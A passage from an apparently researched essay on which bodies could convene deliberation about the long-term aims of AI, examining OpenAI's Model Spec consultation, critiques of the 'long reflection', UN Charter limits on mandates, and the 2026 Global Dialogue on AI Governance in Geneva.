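Where the rankings differed, a researcher and an automated system each proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals for the next version, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. The higher a rule stands in its hierarchy, the fewer changes the company expects to make in response to public input.

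The 80% figure is weak evidence that people share the company's values. OpenAI chose the prompts and acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. Participants compared finished answers without weighing one principle against another. Preferring a frank answer about a conspiracy theory reveals very little about what someone thinks humanity should pursue over centuries. The company also admits that better results would need "more time for deliberation".

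OpenAI's exercise had one advantage over the global assemblies, in that the organiser could carry out whatever it accepted. But this also made OpenAI the judge of its own consultation. OpenAI writes that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet its own staff chose the questions and decided which answers counted. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of feedback.

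### No convener at all

Hanson thinks the long reflection would be dangerous whoever organised it. Within a few decades, small choices by many people add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more power than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks the result could fairly be called a "world government". People would also get used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could stop it from ending, and the pause might become permanent.

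Felix Stocker adds two arguments in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. First, the long reflection is supposed to precede irreversible choices, but making the world safe enough to begin it would already require some, such as a global government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Second, there may be no answer to find. Athens and Sparta each achieved things that the other's way of life ruled out, and Stocker doubts that more thinking would reconcile values that conflict in this way.

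*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses more on the quality of thinking during a long reflection. Competition, commerce and engineering reward people for being right about the world. Without them, the essay predicts, ideas would spread because they were enjoyable to hold or useful for shaming opponents. It also predicts that in a society without growth, people would use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. It concludes that reflection should take place alongside economic growth and the settlement of space.

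On this view, people already use a better method than convened deliberation. Campaigners, rebels, preachers and voters ended legal slavery over several generations without anyone convening them. MacAskill partly agrees. In passages the essay quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, he wants cultural evolution to guide societies towards better moral views, helped by diversity and fairly free migration. Migration helps because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better.

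The essay replies that migration can be a misleading sign of which society is better, because a society that raises no children could be slightly happier and attract more people while depending on newcomers from a society that does raise them. MacAskill also wants to stop any single culture from dominating the rest, perhaps through international norms or laws. Even his open competition between cultures would therefore need some governments to meet and agree on those rules.

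Most of these objections are to a worldwide pause lasting centuries. They apply much less to 200 people meeting for ten days a year while everyone else carries on as normal. Hanson himself accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to allow more thought about especially important actions. Discussing which irreversible decisions to postpone would help to identify those areas.

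Open debate also cannot stop anyone from taking an irreversible step while the argument continues, a weakness its defenders rarely discuss. The debate is not equally open to everyone either. Companies already influence who gets heard, and the bias towards English speakers that the UN's scientific panel found in AI systems adds to the problem.

### The same five requirements

| Requirement | Global assemblies, 2021 and 2026 | OpenAI's exercise, 2025 | Open debate |
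|---|---|---|---|
| Ends as well as means | Partly in 2021, through "fair"; hardly in 2026 | No | Yes |
| People beyond government delegations | Yes, by lottery | Yes, but only readers of English | Yes, with very unequal reach |
| Enough time | 68 and 42 hours, all online; neither group is due to reconvene | No; people ranked answers alone | Unlimited, but nobody has to listen |
| Freedom to leave questions open | Limited; both groups worked towards a joint text | Limited; OpenAI left disagreement among participants to later research | Yes |
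| A recipient with a duty to consider the result | None | None, though OpenAI can act on what it accepts | None |

The global assemblies did much better than the UN's AI dialogue on participants and time. Counting seven hours as a full day, members in 2026 had six days of deliberation, though online, while the OECD's standard is four days in person. But the last row of the table is blank in practice for every alternative, and the UN could fill it. The General Assembly could undertake to reply to a report, as it would under the model mandate, and no foundation or company can make that promise on behalf of governments.

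An independent group could convene the deliberation by choosing the participants, running the discussion and publishing the disagreements. Governments could then receive the report without having written the question. This would answer much of the objection about representation and leave the participants free to criticise the UN Charter. No new mandate is needed, because any member state can ask for a document to be circulated as an official General Assembly paper. Jamaica or the Netherlands could do this for a citizens' assembly on long-term values, but other governments would not have to read or answer the paper.

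## How far a UN mandate can be extended by interpretation

A UN body, unlike a private group, needs a mandate to hold a discussion, and the views described so far differ on how strictly the mandate's wording limits it. If the founding resolution fixes what the Panel and the Dialogue can do, neither has much to offer on long-term values. If officials can stretch a general phrase, as the wide reading of the Declaration requires, no new mandate is needed and governments may have agreed to more than they realise. UN law and practice support a position between these two. An organ with a broad remit can do a great deal that no text describes, but a body set up for one task has much less room.

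### What the Charter allows

Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly can discuss any subject within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it. While the Security Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly can debate it but may not make recommendations about it unless the Council asks. Article 13 requires the Assembly to "initiate studies" that promote cooperation in fields including culture and education. Article 22 lets it establish any subsidiary organ it "deems necessary for the performance of its functions", and the word "deems" leaves that judgement to the Assembly. Creating such a body normally takes a simple majority, but funding it is a budgetary question, which requires two-thirds of the members present and voting.

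Whether humanity's ultimate aims fall within the Charter's scope is open to argument. Article 1 lists the UN's purposes, among them peace, human rights and cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. The last purpose listed is to be a centre for harmonising what nations do "in the attainment of these common ends". A strict reader could conclude that governments fixed the ends in 1945 and gave the UN a role only in pursuing them. The General Assembly has been less strict. In a 2011 resolution initiated by Bhutan, it called the pursuit of happiness "a fundamental human goal" and invited states to devise ways of measuring it. After that, a government would struggle to argue that the aims of AI systems lie outside the Assembly's remit.

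The Secretary-General has much narrower formal powers. Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter, Articles 97 to 101, makes him the "chief administrative officer". He carries out the functions that the Assembly and the councils entrust to him, reports to the Assembly every year, and appoints staff under regulations that the Assembly sets. His one explicit political power, in Article 99, is to bring a threat to peace to the Security Council's attention. None of the five articles mentions envoys, advisory panels or public consultations.

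Article 100 gives the Secretary-General some protection. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them, so no ambassador can order him to drop a subject. But the Assembly appoints him on the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto, and the Assembly also approves his budget. So a Secretary-General who wants a second term or funding still has reason to be careful.

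### Implied powers

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents. The Charter doesn't mention such claims, but in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) the court held that the UN also has powers "conferred upon it by necessary implication" because they are essential to its duties.

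The judges argued for this particular power on the grounds that people the UN sends on dangerous missions need protection to do their work properly. If they depended on their own governments for it, they could lose the independence that Article 100 demands, so the UN must be able to bring the claim itself. The judges also wrote that the rights and duties of an organisation like the UN depend on its purposes and functions as stated or implied in its founding documents "and developed in practice". Lawyers who defend a novel UN activity can therefore cite what UN bodies have done before as well as the text.

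The American judge, Hackworth (1949), disagreed in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*. He argued that an implied power had to grow out of an express one and be needed to exercise it. He found no such power to draw on and thought the majority had assumed the power was necessary.

Convening people to discuss long-term values would probably fail even the majority's more generous test. The UN has worked for eight decades without doing this, so it is hard to call such discussions essential. However, the Assembly does not need an implied power, because Articles 10 and 22 already let it discuss the subject and create a body to discuss it. The doctrine matters more to a Secretary-General acting alone, who has no such articles to rely on.

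The International Court of Justice gave UN organs more freedom in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). France and the Soviet Union were refusing to pay for UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo, and opponents of the charges argued that only the Security Council could take action on peace and security. The court found by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the General Assembly could divide among its members.

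In the same opinion, the International Court of Justice presumed that the UN is acting within its powers when it takes action appropriate for one of its stated purposes. The judges called those purposes "broad indeed", though not unlimited. They also noted that the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret the Charter. Each organ must therefore, "in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". A government that thought a debate on humanity's aims was beyond the Charter would have no court to stop it and could only try to win the vote.

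Percy Spender, an Australian judge who voted with the court's majority, warned that questions about the limits of UN powers rarely leave the UN, where the majority of member states rules, so in practice that majority can act beyond those limits. The objectors' one remaining remedy was to withhold money. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay after the opinion, and the Assembly avoided voting for most of its 1964 session so that it would not have to decide whether the Soviet Union had lost its vote over the arrears.

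A later case shows the limit more clearly. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons would be breaking international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to answer, citing the "principle of speciality", under which states give an international organisation powers only for the common interests they entrust to it. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but its work on them would be the same whether or not their use was legal. On the same day the court answered a very similar question from the General Assembly, because the UN has powers "of general scope" and its remit includes disarmament.

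The ruling does not strictly apply to the Panel, which is a subsidiary body and not an organisation with its own treaty, but its reasoning fits the Panel well. The Panel can measure how chatbots affect children or elections without settling what AI ought to be for. If the judges' logic holds, that question belongs to a body with a general remit, most obviously the Assembly. This argument supports the narrow view of the Panel without relying on the word "non-prescriptive".

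### Cases where practice went further than the text

Peacekeeping, which no article of the Charter describes, is the largest example. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a plan for an emergency force, and it approved his definition of the force's functions three days later. No state voted against either step. The plan rested on the consent of the countries concerned, which allowed the International Court of Justice in 1962 to distinguish the force from enforcement action, which only the Security Council may order. A discussion of values would demand even less of states, since none would have to admit soldiers.

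A closer precedent is the UN's envoy on technology, a post that governments had not asked for. In a June 2019 report commissioned by António Guterres, his High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation suggested what such an envoy might do, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. Guterres adopted the idea in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and announced that he would appoint one. In their anniversary declaration of September 2020, governments promised to improve digital cooperation and agreed that the UN could provide a platform for everyone involved. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had co-led the work of the 2019 panel, took up the post in June 2022.

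His office carried out the Roadmap and worked towards the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose a new office "building on and incorporating" the envoy's activities and resources, according to the text reproduced in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. The Assembly approved the office in December 2024 (resolution 79/258, according to the UN Digital Library's *UN. Envoy of the Secretary-General on Technology*), and it opened on 1 January 2025. The idea had come from the Secretary-General's own panel five and a half years earlier.

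The Secretary-General did much the same with AI. The Roadmap had also proposed an advisory body, and the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* gave its task as analysing the international governance of AI and making recommendations on it. He launched the body on 26 October 2023, and in remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he calls it "my" advisory body. China Daily's *UN chief launches advisory body on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that its recommendations would feed into preparations for the Summit of the Future. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI, and governments committed themselves to both in the Compact that month. The Panel and the Dialogue therefore stem partly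 from the work of a body that governments had never mandated, although their terms were closely negotiated.

These cases show how much a Secretary-General can start without permission if governments later find the result useful. They are weaker evidence that a Secretary-General could do the same for deliberation on values. Most governments already wanted help with digital cooperation, and both the envoy and the advisory body dealt with coordination and policy. Neither asked what the technology should ultimately be for, so governments had no occasion to object on that ground.

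### A committee that states reined in

The Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights is the clearest warning for an expert body that extends its mandate. Its independent experts answered to the Commission on Human Rights, a body of governments. At first they did research, but they later adopted resolutions criticising particular countries, including one on China in August 1989, a few weeks after the killings around Tiananmen Square. In 2000 the Commission told them to stop adopting resolutions on individual countries. When the Human Rights Council replaced the Commission, it also replaced the Sub-Commission with an Advisory Committee of 18 experts, who advise only when the Council asks and may not adopt resolutions.

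Members of the Panel are in a similar position. They serve in a personal capacity, but if the Panel announced which values AI systems should follow, governments could narrow its terms at the review of the Compact, where they have reserved the right to decide whether the Panel continues. Its scientific work might also suffer, because governments that disliked its views on values would have a reason to dismiss its evidence.

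States can also block a post before anyone fills it. Like the technology envoy, the Special Envoy for Future Generations started as a proposal from Guterres, but according to Tilbury the Assembly's budget committee declined to fund it in June 2025, leaving no envoy to interpret the mandate.

### UN80 and the resolution of 31 March 2026

Guterres launched the UN80 initiative in March 2025, the UN's 80th anniversary year, to make the organisation leaner while money was short. The human rights organisation ISHR's *UN80* describes the initiative's three strands as budget cuts, a review of mandates and more than 80 proposals for structural reform. The UN has adopted more than 40,000 mandates since its creation, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly passes resolution overhauling mandate system across UN bodies*. IISD's *UNGA Strengthens Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (2026) traces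 the negotiations on mandates back to the Secretary-General's July 2025 report. Carolyn Schwalger, New Zealand's ambassador, chaired the negotiations with Brian Wallace of Jamaica, who had earlier co-facilitated the Declaration on Future Generations.

The Assembly adopted the outcome on 31 March 2026 as resolution 80/251, by 168 votes to 4 with no abstentions. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia voted against it. Russia had already failed to amend the text or to get another month of talks.

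The UN General Assembly's resolution *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) opens with principles for the whole UN system. The most relevant to interpretation is that "decisions on mandates are the exclusive prerogative of Member States". UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026) reports that Nicaragua's delegate insisted on the same principle and complained that the resolution gave the Secretariat "disproportionate" flexibility in reviewing mandates.

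Officials have to interpret a mandate before carrying it out, and the principle does not forbid that. An Assembly resolution also cannot amend the Secretary-General's powers under the Charter. But a government that objects to an advisory body the Secretary-General creates on his own initiative can now cite a principle that 168 states voted for. Guterres created the technology envoy before that principle existed, but his successor will work under it.

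States that propose a mandate must now supply a concept note covering its rationale, expected impact, existing mandates in the same area, likely cost, a lead UN body and a timetable. They have also committed to giving mandates well-defined scopes and objectives, implementation road maps and, where appropriate, clauses on when the mandate should end. Every new or renewed mandate is to include a review clause, with a suggested cycle of three to five years. States have promised to mandate meetings and reports only where a resolution's objectives require them.

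These rules leave less room for interpretation. An official can read a good deal into "the important advisory and advocacy role" that the Declaration assigns to the UN, or into the "ethical" implications of AI in the Dialogue's list of subjects. A text with a tight scope and a road map has fewer such phrases, so supporters of a new mandate will have to ask openly for a discussion of values and justify it.

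The model mandate for a citizens' assembly could meet most of the requirements, since it has a defined task and a fixed number of days, and it would repeat every five years, which is within the suggested review cycle. Its sponsors would have trouble with the commitment to review mandates for "outcomes and impact" as well as activities, because a careful record of disagreement about what matters is a good outcome for such an assembly, but a budget officer could easily see it as a failure by the 200 members to agree.

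Existing mandates are also under review. By the end of December 2026 the Secretary-General must identify those that are inactive, duplicative or fully implemented, and a working group open to all states has until 30 April 2027 to finish its tasks. Adopted mandates remain valid until states carry them out, let them expire or decide otherwise. The Assembly exempted several kinds of mandate from the review unless states agree to include them, including Charter mandates, universal norms and mandates that create institutions. The dormant Trusteeship Council is exempt on this basis. Resolution 79/325 created the Panel and the Dialogue, so it should count as institution-creating, and the review of the Compact will deal with it separately.

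However, governments agreed on the principle that all UN mandates should serve the Charter's purposes "while taking into account the needs and interests of future generations", which echoes the central phrase of the Declaration. The co-chairs of the Dialogue or the head of a UN agency could cite this principle when they consider people not yet born in their existing work. It does not give anyone a new task, and "taking into account" is a low bar, but a government would find it awkward to claim that future generations are outside a UN body's remit.

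### One question, five routes

The differences between the possible conveners are easier to see with a specific question, such as "What should very capable AI systems serve in the long run, and how much should later generations decide?"

| Route | What it could do with the question | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel | Publish a thematic brief on existing research into what people in different countries want AI to serve, and on how hard it is to change a system's goals after release | It cannot answer the question or run a public consultation; civilian AI only |
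| The Dialogue | Make it a main topic and record the different answers in the co-chairs' summary | Two days a year for every subject; nobody has to reply; civilian AI only |
| An envoy | Consult widely, publish the results and press governments to keep choices open | The post is empty; the proposed functions are advice and advocacy |
| The plenary on future generations | Debate whether fixing the aims of AI now is compatible with the Declaration, and adopt a resolution if governments agree to negotiate one | Governments called it to review implementation; delegates speak under instructions |
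| The Secretary-General alone | Appoint an advisory group, have it consult the public and include the findings in his reports | He needs donors or a budget; no government has to respond; a successor can drop it |

The Panel could do useful work on the factual parts of the question. Its members may consult outside experts informally, so they could ask anthropologists or scholars of religion for help with a brief. They also meet the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and a delegate could use one of these meetings to ask what the evidence shows about people's wishes for AI. The Panel's co-chairs could justifiably reply with survey results and decline to say which wishes are right.

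Most of the attention in the Dialogue so far has gone to the "ethical" implications of AI, but the UN General Assembly also listed "robust human oversight" among its subjects. Delegates who discuss oversight usually have today's users and regulators in mind, but people in 2100 who cannot correct a system released in 2030 have no oversight of it either. Co-chairs could therefore raise the part of the question that concerns later generations under a heading governments already accept, which would stretch the mandate much less than a session on what AI should ultimately serve.

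The plenary on future generations suits the same part of the question. Governments will be reviewing how well they have safeguarded the interests of people not yet born, so it would be reasonable to ask whether any state or company has made choices about AI that those people will be unable to undo. The plenary's subject is also not limited to civilian uses, so it could cover military AI systems, which may be the hardest to change. The question of what AI should serve fits a review of implementation much less well, but the plenary is a meeting of the General Assembly, which could add the question to its agenda if enough governments wanted it.

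Of the five, the Secretary-General acting alone can go furthest without a new mandate. He already has to report to the plenary on the Declaration's implementation. In 2027 he could, on his own initiative, appoint an advisory group, ask it to hold citizens' assemblies on the AI question with voluntary funding, and publish the assemblies' conclusions in that report. Governments would then receive the conclusions at a meeting they had called themselves. He could defend this as implementing the Declaration, because governments promised in it to foster dialogue between cultures and religions and to work with outside groups on long-term ideas.

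Guterres's advisory body on AI entered the negotiations on the Compact by nearly the same path, so the idea is more realistic than it sounds. It would still fail one of the five requirements, the duty to reply. It also depends on the next Secretary-General, who takes office in January 2027. He or she would need to be determined to include a chapter on what machines should ultimately serve, because the budget is shrinking and the Assembly has just asked for reports that are "more focused and user-oriented".

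## What the first Global Dialogue discussed, and whether it was deliberation

Paragraph 4(c) of resolution 79/325 allows delegates to discuss the ethical implications of AI, and the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the only evidence so far of how they use that permission. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, quote a description of it as a space for governments and others "to deliberate on today's most pressing AI challenges". Speakers had little time and hardly anyone answered anyone else, so it was not deliberation in any demanding sense, though a few speakers did ask what AI is for.

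### Eight months of preparation

Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, appointed ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tammsaar told journalists that they had worked on the meeting for 248 days and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Consultations began in January 2026 and took place online, in person and in writing.

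Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. The co-chairs also asked how they should structure the Dialogue and what it could add to existing meetings. The written suggestions were probably the most thoughtful part of the process, since contributors had time to think and could question the design of the event. However, they wrote to the co-chairs, not to one another, and Aneja and Gupta found it unclear how far the co-chairs would use the suggestions.

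The co-chairs merged seven subjects into four themes to fit them into two days. They paired safe AI with the compatibility of governance approaches, capacity gaps with open-source software, and human rights with transparency and oversight. Only the implications of AI, the subject of paragraph 4(c), had their own theme. The part of the mandate most open to a discussion of goals therefore got more time than any other subject.

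### Two days in Geneva

The programme below follows eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, with times converted to Geneva time, except that Monday's thematic discussions ran longer than the two hours listed there.

| Day | Time | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 08:20–09:30 | Opening ceremony |
| | 09:30–10:30 | The Panel presents its report |
| | 10:30–12:30 | Plenary for governments |
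| | 12:30–13:30 | Plenary for other stakeholders |
| | 15:00 to about 18:15 | Two parallel discussions: the implications of AI; AI divides |
| Tuesday | 09:00–12:00 | Two parallel discussions: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; human rights |
| | 13:30–15:00 | Existing initiatives on AI governance |
| | 15:00–16:30 | Plenary for governments, continued |
| | 16:30–18:00 | "Dialogue of Dialogues", reflecting on the thematic discussions |
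| | 18:00–18:30 | Closing ceremony |

The co-chairs' summary, as CADE reports it, puts attendance at over 3,000 people. More than 60 of them were ministers, and 163 countries and upwards of 1,000 stakeholder organisations sent representatives. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries. Tammsaar also spoke of more than 4,000 on the first day, so the higher figures may count registrations. The government plenaries lasted only three and a half hours, enough for 77 seconds per delegation if all 163 had spoken.

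### The session on the implications of AI

Monday afternoon's session on paragraph 4(c) was the most likely place for a discussion of ends. Its co-chairs were Marc-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, and Rashid Khan, co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai. In his opening remarks, which the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications* transcribes, Khan said the question was "not whether AI matters, but how its benefits actually reach people". He thought the world had enough principles but lacked practical mechanisms, and he asked speakers for specifics about what had worked in their countries.

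Khan then divided the afternoon into five "lenses": social, economic, cultural and linguistic, technical, and environmental. Khan added the environment, which the General Assembly had not listed, just after an official from the UN Environment Programme complained about the omission. Khan also left out ethics, which the Assembly had listed. The session's published title omits "ethical" too, perhaps by accident, although the description underneath quotes paragraph 4(c) in full.

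Most of what followed was about means and access. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, described how his country had trained teachers to use AI, and urged governments to use it wisely instead of racing to be first. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, then had 25 minutes for a panel of five, enough to ask each panelist one question and only one of them a second. A Google executive explained how the company adds languages to its products. The head of AI products at AI Singapore advised poorer countries not to spend their budgets on competing for computing power.

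Twenty-two people then spoke from the floor for about three minutes each, and a few came close to asking what ends AI should serve. Iran's representative called AI "a test of our values" and said it was legitimate only when it served humanity, dignity and justice. He used the point to condemn damage to a university's computers in April, then proposed five regional projects. South Korea's representative said that governments "must keep sight of what all of this is for" and answered that technology should serve people, which leaves open what would serve them. Diana Mosquera, who runs the Ecuadorian organisation Diversa, asked for better reporting on energy and water, among other things. She concluded that nobody should treat AI's development as already decided and that "we can still choose what type of AI we build or for whom".

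Armenia's first deputy minister of high-tech industry made the most direct attempt. He departed from his prepared speech to say that everyone kept calling for cooperation without saying on what, and that governments needed to be specific about where they wanted to go and what they wanted to achieve. He was the last speaker before the second panel, whose moderator promised "no more principles" and turned to measurement, oversight and interoperability. Nobody took up his question or objected that it was outside the Dialogue's mandate.

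### Whose values, and which ends

Some governments said that AI should follow each country's own values. Oman's representative said that no foreign company could know a country's values better than the people who live there. Sri Lanka's envoy argued that people would not trust advice from a system that spoke their language but did not recognise their "local value systems". Russia wanted international rules to respect sovereign equality and non-interference in internal affairs.

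Nick Ashton-Hart, a member of a UN working group on data governance speaking for himself, took the other side. He argued that assumptions in a model's design carry over into every product developers build on it. Correcting them, he said, takes people from many backgrounds working together, which too much emphasis on sovereignty can prevent.

This disagreement was a good place for a deliberation to start. If each state may settle the matter for its own population, humanity has much less to discuss together. But leaving it to states assumes that each country has one set of values, and it does not help with systems that operate across borders or with irreversible choices. Russia, Ashton-Hart and Oman spoke within five speeches of one another, but the format gave nobody a chance to question them.

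Other speakers made judgements about what is worth pursuing without presenting them as such. Kitty van der Heijden of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said that AI in schools should follow the logic of child development, not commerce, which is a view about what schools are for. Lacina Koné, who heads the intergovernmental organisation Smart Africa, said that Africans needed better farming, health care and education, not "AI girlfriends or AI boyfriends". Many people would agree, but some lonely people would not, and the panel moved on.

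The clearest case concerned work. Karis said AI would leave people more time for holidays and for thinking. Koné wanted to judge AI in Africa partly by how many jobs it created. Doumba had earlier called for "new measures of success", and in closing he gave the session's answer: jobs created and improved, languages that thrive, and communities that see their knowledge reflected. These are sensible measures, but the participants had not chosen them over others. A country that aims for more work would use AI differently from one that aims for more free time, but nobody compared the two aims in three hours of discussion.

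### What the co-chairs reported

In their summary, López and Tammsaar identify four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds promise for development and better lives, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still influence which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
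3. Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it "a distinctive convening platform".

In the first area, the co-chairs repeat all six adjectives from paragraph 4(c), including "ethical", but do not say what the ethical implications are. None of the four areas concerns what AI should be for. The list also omits Armenia's question and the disagreement about national values, as one would expect of a list of points on which people were converging.

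The co-chairs come closest to claiming a role for the UN as a convener in the fourth area, but the work they describe there, making approaches compatible and existing initiatives more coherent, is coordination. Taken alone, the four points suggest that the narrow view of the Dialogue was right, but the transcript of Monday's session shows that participants were willing to go a little further.

### How participants judged it

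Before the meeting, Tammsaar hoped that it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to ITU, and Baerbock used the same phrase in Geneva. In San Francisco in 1945, fifty states spent two months negotiating the UN Charter, whose first article sets out the organisation's purposes. To match that, the Geneva meeting would have had to produce some agreement on what governing AI is meant to achieve. Both co-chairs promised less. López told reporters that the summary would provide foundations for 2027, and Tammsaar said that the discussion had to start somewhere.

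Aneja and Gupta welcomed the attempt to move the discussion away from the usual group of Western countries, but they thought the UN took it for granted that wider access to AI is "inherently desirable" and treated a lack of access as a deficit. The programme reflected this by putting opportunities and capacity gaps ahead of safety and rights. They argue that this framing rules out asking who benefits, or whether AI helps development at all.

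"Rules out" is a little strong. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group, used her first answer on Robinson's panel to reject the idea that AI is inevitable, and Karis said that people should also learn when not to use it. But Aneja and Gupta are right about the starting point, because the organisers asked how to spread AI's benefits. A speaker who doubted that aim had to use part of a three-minute slot to move away from the question.

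Aneja and Gupta found little attempt to say who was responsible for the harms under discussion, and almost nothing about AI in war or domestic surveillance. The Assembly had excluded military AI from the Dialogue's mandate, but not surveillance of civilians. Secretary-General António Guterres still raised "killer robots" at the opening, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Aneja and Gupta also regret that the United States stayed outside the Dialogue or on its margins. They want fewer conversations and more enforceable obligations, at least for harms that researchers have already documented, and would keep further deliberation for questions that are still open. Long-term values are clearly among those questions, so their proposal would leave room to discuss them.

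The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, civil-society groups, academics and investors, was more positive. Its *Civil Society Read Out Report* commends the co-chairs and calls the Dialogue a welcome beginning, but asks for a more inclusive and rights-based second meeting. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcribes the remarks of a panellist who cited the coalition's work on Tuesday afternoon. He argued that people need a shared language for what they are trying to achieve and avoid, and that international human rights law provides it. Like defenders of the Declaration's existing principles, he sees the ends as largely settled and the task as applying them.

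Marianna Richardson attended for the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings together religious groups that might have been expected to press the question of what AI is for. But her account, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), describes the second day's discussion as "a continuation of the same concerns and hopeful recommendations" and is mostly about side events, including one on disinformation. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, presents the whole meeting as a discussion of the risks of a widening technological gap between countries.

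### Geneva against the five requirements

**The Dialogue barely met the criterion of discussing ends as well as means.** The mandate allowed discussion of ends and several speakers raised them, but the organisers asked for practical lessons, and no session's programme included a question about ends.

**The Dialogue partly met the criterion of including participants beyond government delegations.** Companies, charities and universities could register and speak, which is more than most UN meetings allow. The organisers also alternated between governments and others in Monday's list of speakers. But 9 of the 14 people they called from outside national governments did not come to the lectern, so governments made 17 of the 22 statements. According to eTrade for all, people could not register for the Geneva meeting in a purely personal capacity, so a citizen chosen by lot who represented no organisation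 could not have attended.

**The Dialogue did not meet the criterion of enough time.** Monday's session lasted three hours and 17 minutes, according to UN Web TV's *Thematic discussion 1*, and Tuesday morning's session on safe AI lasted just under three hours. The thematic discussions ran in pairs, so nobody could attend more than about six hours of them. Members of the 2026 global citizens' assembly had 42 hours for a single subject. Microphones switched off automatically, cutting off Egypt's delegate during a call for meaningful inclusion and Finland's under-secretary during the second of his three announced points.

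**Participants were mostly free to leave questions open.** This was Geneva's best result. Governments had no joint text to negotiate, so speakers could disagree without blocking anything. The co-chairs, however, were looking for agreement. Tammsaar told reporters that governments could put aside their ideological differences to protect children. That is a good reason to begin with children, but a process that keeps choosing such subjects will not get to the ones on which people's values conflict.

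**The first Dialogue had no recipient with a duty to consider its result.** The summary, the written submissions and the Panel's report will inform the talks among governments before the second Dialogue, but no government has to respond to any of them.

The UN working group on data governance, to which Ashton-Hart belongs, did better on participants and time. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme Patriota, described it to Monday's session. Half of its 54 members represent states and half do not. They had met six times and written a first draft, though they had not yet agreed on how national data systems should work together. They discuss data rules, so they are no closer to discussing ends. But the same people keep coming back and have to deal with one another's objections, while most speakers in Geneva spoke only once.

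### What one meeting cannot show

The transcripts don't cover the 24 side events Tammsaar counted, or delegates' conversations over lunch and in corridors, where some may have changed their minds. Nobody seems to have surveyed participants before and after the Dialogue, as the evaluators of the 2021 citizens' assembly did, so any such change went unrecorded. Straight after the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre held a session in the same city with both co-chairs. According to a Global Network Initiative report, participants discussed the Dialogue's four themes in four small groups, and could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. It is much easier to change one's mind in those conditions than in a series of timed speeches.

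It is also hard to say why ends got so little attention. The mandate may discourage the subject, the format may leave no room for it, or governments may not be interested. Geneva is some evidence against the first explanation, since nobody challenged the speakers who raised ends. It doesn't help decide between the other two, because nobody had enough time to show whether they were interested. It also doesn't show how the discussion would go with the United States fully involved, which could sharpen disagreement about values and make the results of the discussion more important.

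The co-chairs for 2027, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, could learn more by giving the Armenian minister's question a whole session and seating people in small groups. If delegates still read out prepared statements about access, lack of interest would be the better explanation.

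## Whether governments would allow it and pay for it: the unfilled envoy post and the votes on AI

Speakers in Geneva could raise questions about values without their governments having to provide anything, but a convener would need staff, money and a senior official willing to defend the subject. The closest thing to a test of whether governments would provide these is Guterres's attempt to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, a post they declined to fund. Their votes on AI are more encouraging, with large majorities supporting the new bodies. But the United States, which owes the UN more money than any other state, voted against the appointment of the Panel's members.

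### An appointment "in the coming weeks"

The idea of an envoy is older than Guterres's 2021 report. Adam Day, writing for the United Nations University in October 2024, finds a similar idea in the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report on sustainable development. According to The Ecologist's *Envoy for future generations*, the World Future Council has campaigned for the post since governments discussed it at the 2012 Earth Summit.

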